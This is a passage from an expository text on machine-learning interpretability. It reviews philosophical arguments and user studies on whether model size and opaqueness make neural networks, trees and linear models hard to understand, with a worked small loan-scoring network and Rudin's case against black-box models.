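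A network can grow without changing its behaviour. An engineer could copy each of the 128 units in the digit network's first layer and halve the weights leading out of both the original and the copy. The network would then have 203,530 parameters instead of 101,770 but give the same output for every image. Anyone who understood the original network would have almost nothing new to learn.

There is no obvious way to compare counts of different kinds of parts. Räz points out that the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere in a linear model, so a person who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. In a tree, she can't infer the output in one region from the output in another. Ten weights and ten regions are therefore different amounts of information to learn. The procedure that selects a MARS model has to weigh the number of features against the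 number of splits, and Räz finds no theoretical justification for any particular weighting.

Räz identifies four dimensions that affect interpretability: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how non-linear the effect of a single feature is, and how complex the interactions are. A model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a small tree can involve interactions among many features and still be easy to read, because each interaction is only a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Räz concludes that these trade-offs make it hard to give a model a single score for interpretability. Deep neural networks do badly on all four dimensions, so their ranking doesn't depend on how one weighs the dimensions. However, the ranking doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from size.

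### Does size alone make a model uninterpretable?

Zhang and colleagues say that a model's size does not prevent it from being interpretable. They build on Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, adding that explanations should ideally be logical rules and that the understandable terms should come from knowledge of the subject. By this definition, they count a deep decision tree as interpretable, and also a linear model with a great many features, provided that the features are understandable. They also count the source code of the Linux operating system, although they admit that it might overwhelm a developer. They say such models are interpretable even if nobody could simulate them in a short time.

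Those who require simulatability disagree, because they think a person must be able to work through the whole calculation. Räz doesn't require simulatability, but he also restricts interpretability to small trees. He argues that a tree allowed to grow without limit can match any finite dataset perfectly, so a large enough tree can imitate a function nobody can understand. He prefers to say that interpretability declines as a tree grows, rather than pick a size at which it ends. Sokol and Vogt likewise consider a very large tree transparent but not interpretable as a whole.

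Much of this disagreement is about whether people need to understand one decision or the whole model. For one decision by a deep tree, Zhang and colleagues seem to be right, since a short path of tests on familiar quantities is a rule in understandable terms. Their position is weaker for the whole tree. The comparison with Linux doesn't help much, because programmers divided its code into files and functions with descriptive names, which help a developer find the few hundred lines that matter for a fault. The 612th test in a trained tree has no such name or purpose, so a regulator would have no similar guide to the whole tree.

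A linear model with 10,000 features is a harder case for Zhang and colleagues, because every feature can contribute to every decision. Suppose an applicant's ten largest contributions add up to 0.08 in favour of refusal, and each of the remaining 9,990 is 0.001 in one direction or the other. If the directions are random, the small contributions will typically add up to about 0.1 (0.001 multiplied by the square root of 9,990), which could be enough to reverse the decision. An explanation that mentions only the ten largest might therefore point to the wrong decision, but a complete one would have 10,000 items, too many for the applicant to take in even if each is understandable.

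Simulatability is not enough for understanding the cause of a decision. At two seconds per test, a person could work through the forest's 5,000 tests in under three hours. She might then know that 290 of the 500 trees had voted for refusal, but not why. At ten seconds per multiplication, the digit network would take her about 35 eight-hour days, and she would probably know even less about the reasons for its answer. Judging by the deep tree, simulating the whole model isn't necessary either, as long as a person can follow the part that produced the decision.

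Zhang and colleagues require understandable terms as well as rules, and a network's weights don't provide such terms, so their position doesn't make neural networks interpretable by default. On their view, the lack of understandable terms, rather than the number of parameters, is the basic problem for both a network with 101,770 parameters and one with a trillion.

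## Experiments on how well people understand models

How many parts a person can cope with is partly an empirical question, and researchers have studied it by giving volunteers small models and measuring what they could do with them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used this linear model for apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York:

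price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Researchers commonly use four tasks, which this formula can illustrate. The first two are versions of the simulation and counterfactual tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim described. In the simulation task, a participant works out what the model would predict, which is $1,580,000 for an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet. In the counterfactual task, she works out how the prediction would change if the apartment were different. With one bathroom fewer, it falls to $1,230,000. In error detection, she has to notice when the model is wrong. For example, the formula ignores bedrooms, so it overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the fourth task, she makes her own estimate after seeing the model's, and researchers measure how closely she follows it.

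Simulation and counterfactual tasks test what a person knows about the model, while the other two tasks also depend on what she knows about the property market.

### Two features or eight, visible or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. They recruited 3,800 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and nobody took part twice.

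| Experiment | People recruited | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices |
| 2 | 750 | The same apartments at a tenth of the price |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimate each price before and after seeing the model |
| 4 | 800 | Some participants get a warning about unusual apartments |

In the first experiment, they randomly assigned participants to five groups. Two groups had the two-feature model above, and two had a model that also used bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee and the distances to the subway and a school. Within each pair, one group saw the weights and the other saw only the model's predictions. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all of them, so any difference between the groups was due to how the researchers presented the model.

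Participants practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the actual selling price.

People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at simulation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also published analyses of variance, which let us calculate how much each change mattered. The table gives the difference in simulation error in standard deviations, which measure how much participants varied.

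| Change in presentation | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the weights of the two-feature model | 0.6 lower | 0.8 lower |
| Showing the weights of the eight-feature model | 0.2 higher | 0.3 higher |
| Using two features instead of eight, weights visible | 1.1 lower | 1.2 lower |
| Using two features instead of eight, weights hidden | 0.3 lower | 0.2 lower |

Seeing the weights helped people when there were two and slightly hurt when there were eight. Having fewer features made a large difference to people who could see the weights and a small one to people who couldn't. This is probably because it's easy to add $350,000 per bathroom to $1,000 per square foot, but hard to do a sum with eight weights mentally. People who tried may have done worse than those who guessed a sensible price.

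This experiment comes close to testing opaqueness and number of parts together, but it covers only part of each. Hiding the weights tests opaqueness only in the sense of secrecy. The experiment doesn't test what happens when people can see a model's parts but can't interpret them, because its parts refer to familiar things such as bathrooms. Eight weights are also very few, even for a credit model.

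### Following the model and catching its mistakes

Being better able to simulate the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. In Experiment 1, participants' price estimates were about as far from the model's when they saw the two-feature formula as when they had the hidden eight-feature model. The difference was about 0.06 standard deviations and not statistically significant, and Experiment 2 gave a similar result. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of at least $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller one.

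On ordinary apartments, people's errors were about one standard deviation smaller with a model than without one, but they would have been smaller still if people had copied the model's prediction every time. Among people with a model, those who saw all eight weights strayed furthest from its predictions and made the largest errors.

The last two apartments tested whether people detected the model's errors. The two-feature model priced a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment at $1,190,000, although it had sold for $649,000. It priced an invented one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet at $1,516,000. For the invented apartment, the estimates of people who could see the weights were about $37,000 closer to the model's excessive price than those of people who could not. That difference is only 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 in Experiment 2.

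People with no model estimated the real apartment's price most accurately. In both experiments, people who saw the model's weights made larger errors than those who did not.

Experiment 3 approached the question of following differently. Participants first estimated all twelve prices without knowing that a model was coming, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers calculated the weight that each person gave to the model's advice:

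weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and changes their estimate to $900,000 has a weight of 0.5, because they moved halfway to the prediction. The weights did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. It also did not matter whether the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a "model" or to a "human expert".

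That comparison changes both the number of features and the visibility of the weights, so their effects could cancel out. A separate analysis in the paper's appendix found that visibility did affect the weight of advice (p = 0.001), and the signs of the reported tests suggest that people gave visible models slightly more weight. In Experiment 1, by contrast, people who saw the weights followed the model slightly less. The experiments therefore don't show a consistent effect of visibility on how closely people follow a model.

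In Experiment 3, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the two bad predictions. This may be because they had already looked at each apartment by itself and could return to their first estimate. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants were instead looking at their own guess of the model's prediction, which would have been too high if they had simulated the model well.

Experiment 4 removed the simulation step and used only the two-feature model. Without a warning, people who saw the weights once again stayed closer to the bad predictions, by about 0.35 standard deviations, so the effect doesn't depend on having simulated the model first. Other participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For them, seeing the weights made no difference for the three-bathroom apartment described above. For an even stranger apartment,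 with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, those who saw the weights stayed slightly closer to the model's prediction, but the difference was not significant.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people who saw the weights overlooked the odd layout because there was too much information on the screen. The effect of the warning supports this explanation but doesn't establish it. The instructions for the visible two-feature model said that each bathroom "is worth" $350,000, and some participants may have taken this as a fact about the market. A warning would help them too, by giving them a reason to doubt that a third bathroom adds that much to a one-bedroom apartment.

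A person can understand the cause of a prediction without noticing that the prediction is wrong. Someone who knows that three bathrooms contributed $1,050,000 to the predicted price of an apartment understands the model's decision very well by Miller's definition. To see that the price is absurd, she also has to think about who would buy such an apartment.

### Tables, trees and rules

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with an output for each, and in the version they favoured, every applicant matches exactly one entry. They gave credit-scoring models in these formats to business students, none of whom had used any of the formats before. The students had to classify a case, check whether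 a statement was consistent with a model, and judge whether two models were equivalent.

According to the summary in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014), the students answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables than with trees or rules. Larger models made them slower, less accurate and less confident, whatever the format. They also found it considerably harder to answer logical questions about a model than to classify a new case with it.

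The ranking may depend on how researchers measure understanding. In another study from 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson had fifty students compare pairs of models and judge which was easier to understand, and the students preferred trees to rules. One review of the study reports that larger models were harder to understand, at least sometimes, while another reports that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable. These findings are compatible if some of the small models looked wrong to the students. Piltaver and colleagues suspect they did, because the trees were simple and probably conflicted with what the students already knew.

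*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) looked more closely at tree size. Sixty-nine people answered 98 questions about trees with between three and eleven end points. In one task, they had to say which facts about a case would need to change, and which to stay the same, for the tree to put it in another class. In other tasks, they had to classify cases, check statements against the tree, or find a property that was unusual for a class.

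Difficulty depended most on the depth of the deepest end point that a person had to reach to answer the question. The parts of the tree that people needed for one answer therefore mattered more than the size of the whole tree, at least for trees small enough to fit on a screen. Results from trees with eleven end points don't show how people would fare with trees that have a thousand end points.

### What slows people down

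Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, separated several kinds of complexity that a simple count of parts would combine. They wrote rules describing what various imaginary aliens liked to eat or which medicines suited them. Participants couldn't know anything about the aliens beforehand, so they had to use the rules. Piltaver and colleagues had instead based their survey on a dataset of familiar animals, which keeps people interested but also lets them answer from general knowledge.

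Under one rule, an alien might be offered grains or vegetables if the weather is sunny and the alien is calm. The researchers varied the number of rules (two, five or ten lines), the number of terms in each output, and how often the same conditions recurred. They also varied the number of new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that appear repeatedly. They either named a concept, such as "restless" for "cold or hungry", and used that word from then on, or wrote out the conditions each time.

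Besides simulation, participants did two other tasks. In the verification task, they checked whether a recommendation was consistent with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they said whether altering one fact about the alien would affect its satisfaction with the recommendation. The table gives the average extra time each change took, counting only correct answers.

| Change | Recipes | Medicines |
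|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each output | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 seconds | 13 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| A counterfactual question instead of simulation | 14 to 20 seconds | 9 to 21 seconds |

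The effect of repetition was not statistically significant. New concepts had by far the largest effect per item. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine. An earlier report on this research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found a similar pattern. Each new concept added 8.4 seconds for recipes and 4.6 for medicines.

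Naming the concepts slowed people down, which is surprising because a name makes the rules shorter. But the concepts were new, so a participant who saw the word "restless" had to go back and find its definition. Lage and colleagues mention that the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, which works because people already know those agencies. They also cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster.

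None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but that doesn't mean people can cope with any amount of it. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so those who found a question hard could take longer over it. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions, though a bank's customers would include such people, and analysed only 367 of the 900 they had recruited.

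The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on rule length, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a simulation question when the rules were about medicines, and less than a fifth when they were about recipes. So people who can work out what a model does with one case may still struggle to say what it would do if the case were different, even with the rules in front of them.

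### Feeling that one understands

People's impressions of how well they understand a model are sometimes accurate. In the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, students could tell which questions were difficult, and their confidence fell along with their accuracy as the models grew. Participants in the study by Lage and colleagues rated explanations as harder to use when they took longer to answer. But they were paid by the task, so they may have disliked slow explanations because these lowered their hourly earnings.

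In other cases, people's impressions of a model don't match their performance with it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-feature model, but they did not follow it more closely. This small difference in confidence was not significant in Experiment 2.

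Misplaced confidence can also be harmful. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of systems that advise doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much. With short explanations or none, people didn't rely on the system too much, but they trusted it less.

A clear diagram can mislead people about the cause of a prediction. Sokol and Vogt describe a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues in which people who were shown a diagram of a decision tree and asked for the most important feature tended to pick the one in the first test. In the mortgage tree, that would be the credit score. But for a borrower with a score of 740, raising the score to 745 leaves the prediction unchanged, while catching up on her payments changes it. Someone who confidently picked the credit score from the diagram could therefore give her the wrong advice.

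### Lay people and experts

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. They are suitable for questions about refused applicants, but auditors and programmers have more training and more time. Piltaver and colleagues included data-mining experts as well as novices, partly because research on cognitive load suggests that experience with a task reduces the mental effort it takes.

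The apartment experiments include an informal example of experts using a model's visible weights to find its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw that their formula put a very high value on extra bathrooms, and used this to design apartments that the model would get wrong. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box. Yet seeing the weights made participants less likely to notice the same mistakes. The researchers had plenty of time and were looking for errors, while the participants had to price a series of apartments and had no particular reason to suspect the formula.

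Both results are plausible, and together they suggest that showing a model's internals is more useful for inspecting the model than for using it case by case. A bank might therefore show the weights to its auditors but hide them from loan officers by default. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest hiding the internals until a user asks for them, though they did not test this. They also suggest having users make their own prediction first.

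### Whether the tasks measure understanding of a cause

Simulation corresponds to the definition of interpretability as prediction and shares its weakness. A participant who cannot see the model's internals can often guess its output from what she knows about apartments, because she and the model are both fairly accurate. Her success on ordinary apartments therefore shows little about whether she knows what caused the prediction.

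Unusual cases reveal more about how well people understand a model. For the one-bedroom apartments with extra bathrooms, people who could not see inside the model predicted lower prices than it gave. They seem to have assumed that it would take the odd layout into account, as they did themselves. Until then, this mistake had made almost no difference to their predictions.

Knowing the formula can also affect people's judgement before they see the model's output. In a pilot for Experiment 3, participants gave a first estimate for each apartment before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's than other participants. They had apparently learned the weights and started using them. The researchers had collected these first estimates for another purpose, but the result is good evidence that these participants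 understood the model.

Counterfactual tasks are closer to Miller's definition because they require a person to know what the output depends on, but their wording matters. Lage and colleagues changed one fact and asked whether the answer would be different, which a person can determine by applying the rules twice. Piltaver and colleagues required people to find the necessary changes themselves, which is nearer to what a refused applicant needs. If a refusal had two sufficient causes, a question about a single change would not reveal either of them.

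How far people follow a model is, on its own, a poor measure of how well they understand it. A person may reject a prediction because she understands the model and sees its mistake, or because she distrusts a model she doesn't understand. She may also follow the model without understanding it. Participants without access to the weights often did this, and it worked well for ordinary apartments.

All these experiments used small linear models, trees, tables or rules, and they predate current language models. Showing the weights of the digit network from earlier would mean displaying 101,770 numbers. This is unlikely to help a lay person, since showing participants just eight weights made them worse at simulating a model than showing them none. People who predict what a language model will do are in much the same position as the participants with hidden models, because they have to rely on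 past outputs and on what they would do themselves. If the apartment results carry over, they will predict well on ordinary requests and go wrong on unusual ones, where the model may not account for something that seems obvious to them.

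## Why neural networks are classed as uninterpretable

The experiments on how well people understand models used small ones. The view that neural networks are uninterpretable rests mostly on an argument, which we can write out as numbered steps:

1. A model is interpretable to the degree that a human can understand the cause of its decisions.
2. Opaqueness prevents a human from understanding that cause, and so does a large number of parts.
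3. Neural networks are opaque and have a large number of parts.
4. Therefore, neural networks are uninterpretable.

Step 4 doesn't follow if opaqueness and size only make understanding harder rather than prevent it. Premise 3 is also vague, because it could be about all neural networks or just the large ones people usually have in mind.

### The argument in published papers

Karim and colleagues nearly give the whole argument. They quote Miller's definition and call a trained network's weight matrix very big and "incomprehensible noise". They say the weights have no intuitive meaning and are very hard to trace back to the important features. But "noise" isn't quite the right word. The weights must contain information, even if nobody can read it, because the network would stop working if an engineer replaced them with random numbers.

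Karim and colleagues don't treat neural networks as a special case. They also expect a linear model to become uninterpretable when it has a great many features, and they say that combining many trees for better performance makes the result hard to interpret. They also say that a radiologist can interpret a chest X-ray that a cardiologist may not be able to. By the same reasoning, whether a weight matrix is incomprehensible depends on who is reading it.

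*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) contrasts deep networks with decision trees, whose decisions a person can explain by examining how the tree reached them. This doesn't work for a deep network because its internal representations are hard to analyse. The chapter links this difficulty to the number of parameters, which grows with depth and is often in the millions. Size therefore seems to be a cause of the opaqueness rather than a separate obstacle.

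*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by XAI* (2022) omits Premise 2. It states the definition and then describes deep learning models as "difficult to interpret, and thus often treated as a black-box". The same passage recommends methods that help people understand networks from the inside. If those methods work, networks can be interpreted, even if doing so is difficult.

Some authors judge a model's interpretability by its type alone. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* reports that Kotsiantis (2007) considered decision trees and rule learners naturally easy to interpret and neural networks very hard to interpret. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) argues against sorting models into two classes and proposes scoring each one on a spectrum.

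The magazine Nautilus quotes the computer scientist Jason Yosinski as saying that to have some understanding of a network, you would need "some understanding of these 60 million numbers". Few people would expect to manage that, but not every network has that many numbers.

### A network with nine parameters

Here is an invented network that decides on loans from two inputs, income (x₁) and debt (x₂). Both are standardised so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

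h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.3)

score = 1.2h₁ − 0.9h₂ − 0.4

The bank approves the loan if the score is above zero. The network has six weights and three biases. Its two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, lie between the inputs and the output, and nobody has told us what they stand for.

One applicant has an income of 1 and a debt of 0.5, so h₁ is 2 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.75. The sum inside h₂ is −1 + 1 − 0.3 = −0.3, which ReLU turns into 0. Her score is 1.2 × 1.75 − 0.4 = 1.7, so the bank approves the loan. A second applicant has an income of 0.2 and a debt of 1. The sum inside h₁ is −0.6, so h₁ is 0, while h₂ is 1.5. Her score is −0.9 × 1.5 − 0.4 = −1.75, so the bank refuses the loan.

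Anyone who can multiply can trace both decisions, but the refused applicant won't learn much from hearing that h₂ was 1.5. A reader with some algebra can do better by removing the hidden units. Since h₂ can only lower the score, the bank approves an applicant exactly when both of these conditions hold:

2.4x₁ − 1.8x₂ + 0.2 > 0

3.3x₁ − 3.6x₂ + 0.47 > 0

The first expression is the score when only h₁ is above zero, and the second is the score when both units are. Together they set a debt limit that rises with income. For incomes above about 0.05, the limit is roughly 0.92 × income + 0.13, and for lower incomes it is roughly 1.33 × income + 0.11. The refused applicant's limit was 0.31 and her debt was 1. She would have needed a debt below 0.31 or an income above about 0.95. This fully explains why the network refused her without referring to h₁ or h₂.

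A loan officer might call h₁ "ability to repay", because it rises with income and falls with debt, and she might call h₂ "debt burden". These names are reasonable guesses, but nothing in the network confirms them. The value of h₁ also has no fixed unit. If an engineer doubled the three parameters inside h₁ and halved the 1.2 outside it, the first applicant's h₁ would be 3.5 instead of 1.75, but every score would stay the same.

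Names also help give other kinds of model their reputation for being interpretable. A forum post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, disputes the common view that models based on logic, probability or causality are very interpretable and networks aren't. Its example is a causal diagram that connects the season, rain, a sprinkler, a wet sidewalk and a slippery one. The diagram is easy to read largely because its parts are labelled with words. If they were labelled X₁ to X₅ instead, the diagram would be about as informative as h₁.

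Even this network can be misread, as a third applicant shows. Her income is −1 and her debt is −0.8, both well below average. Both hidden units are 0, and her score is −0.4. Her debt is over her limit of −1.22, but a method that measured the effect of small changes would report that neither income nor debt mattered, because small changes in either leave the score at exactly −0.4.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether people can do this kind of tracing. Their 1,000 participants did simulation tasks, and counterfactual tasks in which they knew the model's original prediction. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. The results also fitted the common view that decision trees and logistic regression are easier than neural networks. (Logistic regression is a linear model that turns its total into a probability.)

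The number of operations may explain both findings. The nine-parameter network needs 15 operations (six multiplications, six additions and three comparisons). A linear model with the same two features needs five, and the two-test mortgage tree needs at most two. People may therefore do worse with small networks just because there is more to calculate.

### Opaqueness and number of parts together

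The table classifies four models by opaqueness and number of parts, and lists what a person could understand by reading each model. "Opaque" here means that a model's internal parts have no given meaning.

| | Few parts | Many parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Not opaque** | A list of three rules: any decision, and the whole model | A tree with 5,000 end points: any decision, but not the whole model |
| **Opaque** | The nine-parameter network: any decision, and the whole model after some algebra | A network with millions of parameters: neither |

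Miller's definition is about single decisions, so the first three models are interpretable to a fair degree. The tree has thousands of parts, but a balanced one would need only about thirteen tests per applicant. The small network has hidden units without a meaning, but a reader can eliminate them by substitution. Premise 2 is therefore too strong, since neither having many parts nor having opaque ones prevented understanding by itself. The two properties together make the large network hard to understand, because it has too many hidden units to substitute away and a typical decision depends on a great many of them.

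Opaqueness or the number of parts can still make a model uninterpretable on its own if it is extreme enough. A linear model with 10,000 features has too many parts if they all contribute to each decision. If the bank refused to disclose what x₁ and x₂ were, a reader could still derive the two conditions but couldn't tell the applicant what to change. Unnamed inputs are thus a more serious problem than unnamed hidden units, at least in a small model. Small networks are not always easy to understand either. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) cites a proof that even simple networks can behave chaotically.

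A more defensible version of premise 2 is that people can't understand a decision when too many parts without a meaning contribute to it. The conclusion would then apply to most networks that classify photographs or write text, but not to all neural networks.

At least one neural network model, logistic regression, is widely considered interpretable. As Søgaard points out, a perceptron is a neural network with a single layer, and adding an S-shaped function to it gives logistic regression. According to Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

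Søgaard concludes that nothing about the opacity of deep networks is unique to them. He lists five other learning methods, such as random forests that learn from a stream of data, that are also large, rely on quantities without a defined meaning and train in small steps. He also correctly notes that networks can generally be translated into decision trees, but this is of little practical help. Each of the 128 hidden units in the digit network from earlier can be zero or above zero, so the tree might have to distinguish up to 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) combinations, and it would test weighted sums of pixels rather than single features.

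*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, which looks mainly at a model's form, gives more support to judging models by kind, but the nine-parameter network and one with a billion parameters still have different forms. The parameter values can matter too. If training had set the −0.9 to zero, h₂ would have no effect, and the network would reduce to a single linear condition. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) describes LASSO, a method designed to simplify linear models in a similar way, by shrinking weights until many of them are zero.

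### Linear models against deep networks

Lipton denies that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, because very large ones could be less transparent than "comparatively compact neural networks". People may disagree about how much time is reasonable to spend working through a model, but he thinks their answers can differ by several orders of magnitude at most, because human cognition is so limited.

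The nine-parameter network supports his argument, since it takes 15 operations while a linear model with 500 weights takes about 1,000. But this network is compact, and the claim he disputes is about *deep* networks. Comparing models that do the same task about equally well would be fairer.

Lipton's better argument for that comparison is that deep networks tend to use raw or lightly processed inputs, whereas linear models often need heavily engineered features to match their performance. He cites research on medical records in which linear models could approach the performance of recurrent networks (which process a sequence step by step) only by losing decomposability. A weight on "change in the variability of heart rate, adjusted for missing readings", for example, is harder to explain to a doctor than a weight on "heart rate".

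Raw inputs are only limited help in explaining a decision, though. The brightness of a pixel has a clear meaning, but a radiologist learns almost nothing from being told that pixel 31,207 raised the probability of cancer. The network must combine thousands of pixels before it has anything a radiologist would recognise, and those combinations are in the hidden units.

Familiar features can also have misleading weights. In Lipton's flu example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. *Scope of Interpretability*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, describes a house-price model with a negative weight on the number of rooms. This can happen because the model already includes the size of the house, and buyers may prefer fewer, larger rooms. The chapter still calls the weights of a linear model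 arguably more interpretable than those of a deep network. That seems right, because a reader who knows the other features can work out why the weight on rooms is negative, but usually has no list of familiar features to consult for a weight in the middle of a deep network.

Lipton's argument refutes the claim that every linear model is more interpretable than every network. But a linear model may still be more interpretable than a network of similar size when both use familiar features, and the results of Slack and colleagues suggest that it is. Lipton also accepts that linear models have an advantage in algorithmic transparency. He recommends only that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which definition they are using.

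### Explaining a network without understanding it

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable, by standards that philosophers of science have discussed since the 1940s. On one of these accounts, a person explains an event by deducing it from particular facts and at least one law. For example, a steel ball moved because someone brought a magnet close to it and magnets attract steel. For a network, the weights and the rule for choosing an output take the place of the law, and the input supplies the facts. The calculation that ended in −1.75 is an explanation of this type.

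Their main example, the breast-tissue program mentioned earlier, is a network with 18 layers. It agreed with expert assessments in 77% of test cases, which used four categories of tissue, and in 90% of cases when a hospital used it. Writing out how it classified one image would take an enormous number of steps. But they argue that a long deduction is still a deduction, so added complexity can make an explanation harder to understand without stopping it from being an explanation. They reach the same conclusion for explanations based on statistical laws, causal processes and mechanisms.

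Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that someone can have an explanation without understanding it, as students often do, because on most current theories understanding something requires both having an explanation and grasping it. They are replying to the objection, which Miller raises about bare chains of causes, that something nobody can follow doesn't explain anything.

This disagreement is largely about the word "explanation". The four-step argument holds either way, because Miller's definition requires understanding, and Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher agree that complexity reduces understanding. Their view matters more for deciding what to do next. If the full calculation is already an explanation, the remaining task is interpretation, which means making that explanation easier to understand.

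They illustrate this with a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. For positive inputs, one can replace the network with the simpler rule that the output equals the input. The nine-parameter network can be simplified in the same way. For the first applicant and everyone else with only h₁ above zero, the score is exactly 2.4x₁ − 1.8x₂ + 0.2. Any network built from weighted sums and ReLU has such a formula for each input. In the digit network, however, the formula would have 784 weights for each digit, and a small change to the image could make the formula invalid.

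### The training code and the trained weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest that people already understand networks fairly well through the code that trains them. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand such code. After training, the network has millions of weights, and the two researchers know nobody who feels they grasp how it works. They conclude that the code makes a network much easier to understand than the weights do.

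One explanation for why some decision procedures are easier to understand than others is how far they can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody knows a similarly short way to judge a position in Go. Recognising objects seems to be more like Go. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters. Even the compressed versions were not readable.

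Lillicrap and Kording think this complexity comes from the world. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and these facts don't follow from any shorter principle. If they are right, a network that does a complicated task well must have many parts. But the same reasoning applies to any other model that does the task equally well, so a decision tree that could play Go as well as a neural network would presumably be enormous too.

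The training code doesn't reveal the cause of a particular decision. The code for the nine-parameter network might fit on half a page, but if another bank ran it on different records, it could produce a network that approved the applicant with an income of 0.2 and a debt of 1. Explaining why *this* network refused her requires its weights, or the debt limit derived from them. The code is more useful for building or changing such systems, which is the use Lillicrap and Kording emphasise.

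Lipton is less confident that people understand training, saying that researchers don't understand how the optimisation procedures for deep networks work and can't guarantee in advance that they will succeed on a new problem. Both views can be correct, since a programmer can know what every line of a procedure does without knowing what result it will produce.

Lillicrap and Kording admit that they could be wrong about weights. People may one day find a compact language for describing trained networks, or someone may prove that none exists. They also say that a network should be far easier to understand than a brain, because researchers have all the information about the network and can run any experiment on it. Researchers who study the inside of networks rely on this access.

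### Rudin's case against black boxes

The classification matters most where a decision can seriously harm someone. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for using models that are interpretable from the start in such cases, rather than black boxes with post-hoc explanations.

Many people accept black boxes because they expect them to be more accurate. Nautilus describes a chart by a programme manager at DARPA, the American military research agency, that ranks deep networks as the least understandable modern method and decision trees as the most. Rudin reprints a similar chart from DARPA's call for proposals and objects that it is not based on data. She says that when the features are meaningful, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms'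 performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let her team find errors in the data, which led to significant improvements.

Her main example is COMPAS, the secret score for the risk of reoffending. She compares it with a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
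- anyone with more than three prior offences

and no arrest for everybody else. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

Having so many factors creates other problems. Rudin points out that if people make typing errors in 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error (about 73% of them, for 130 independent entries). COMPAS also doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and some judges may not know this. A judge using the three rules can see at once what they leave out.

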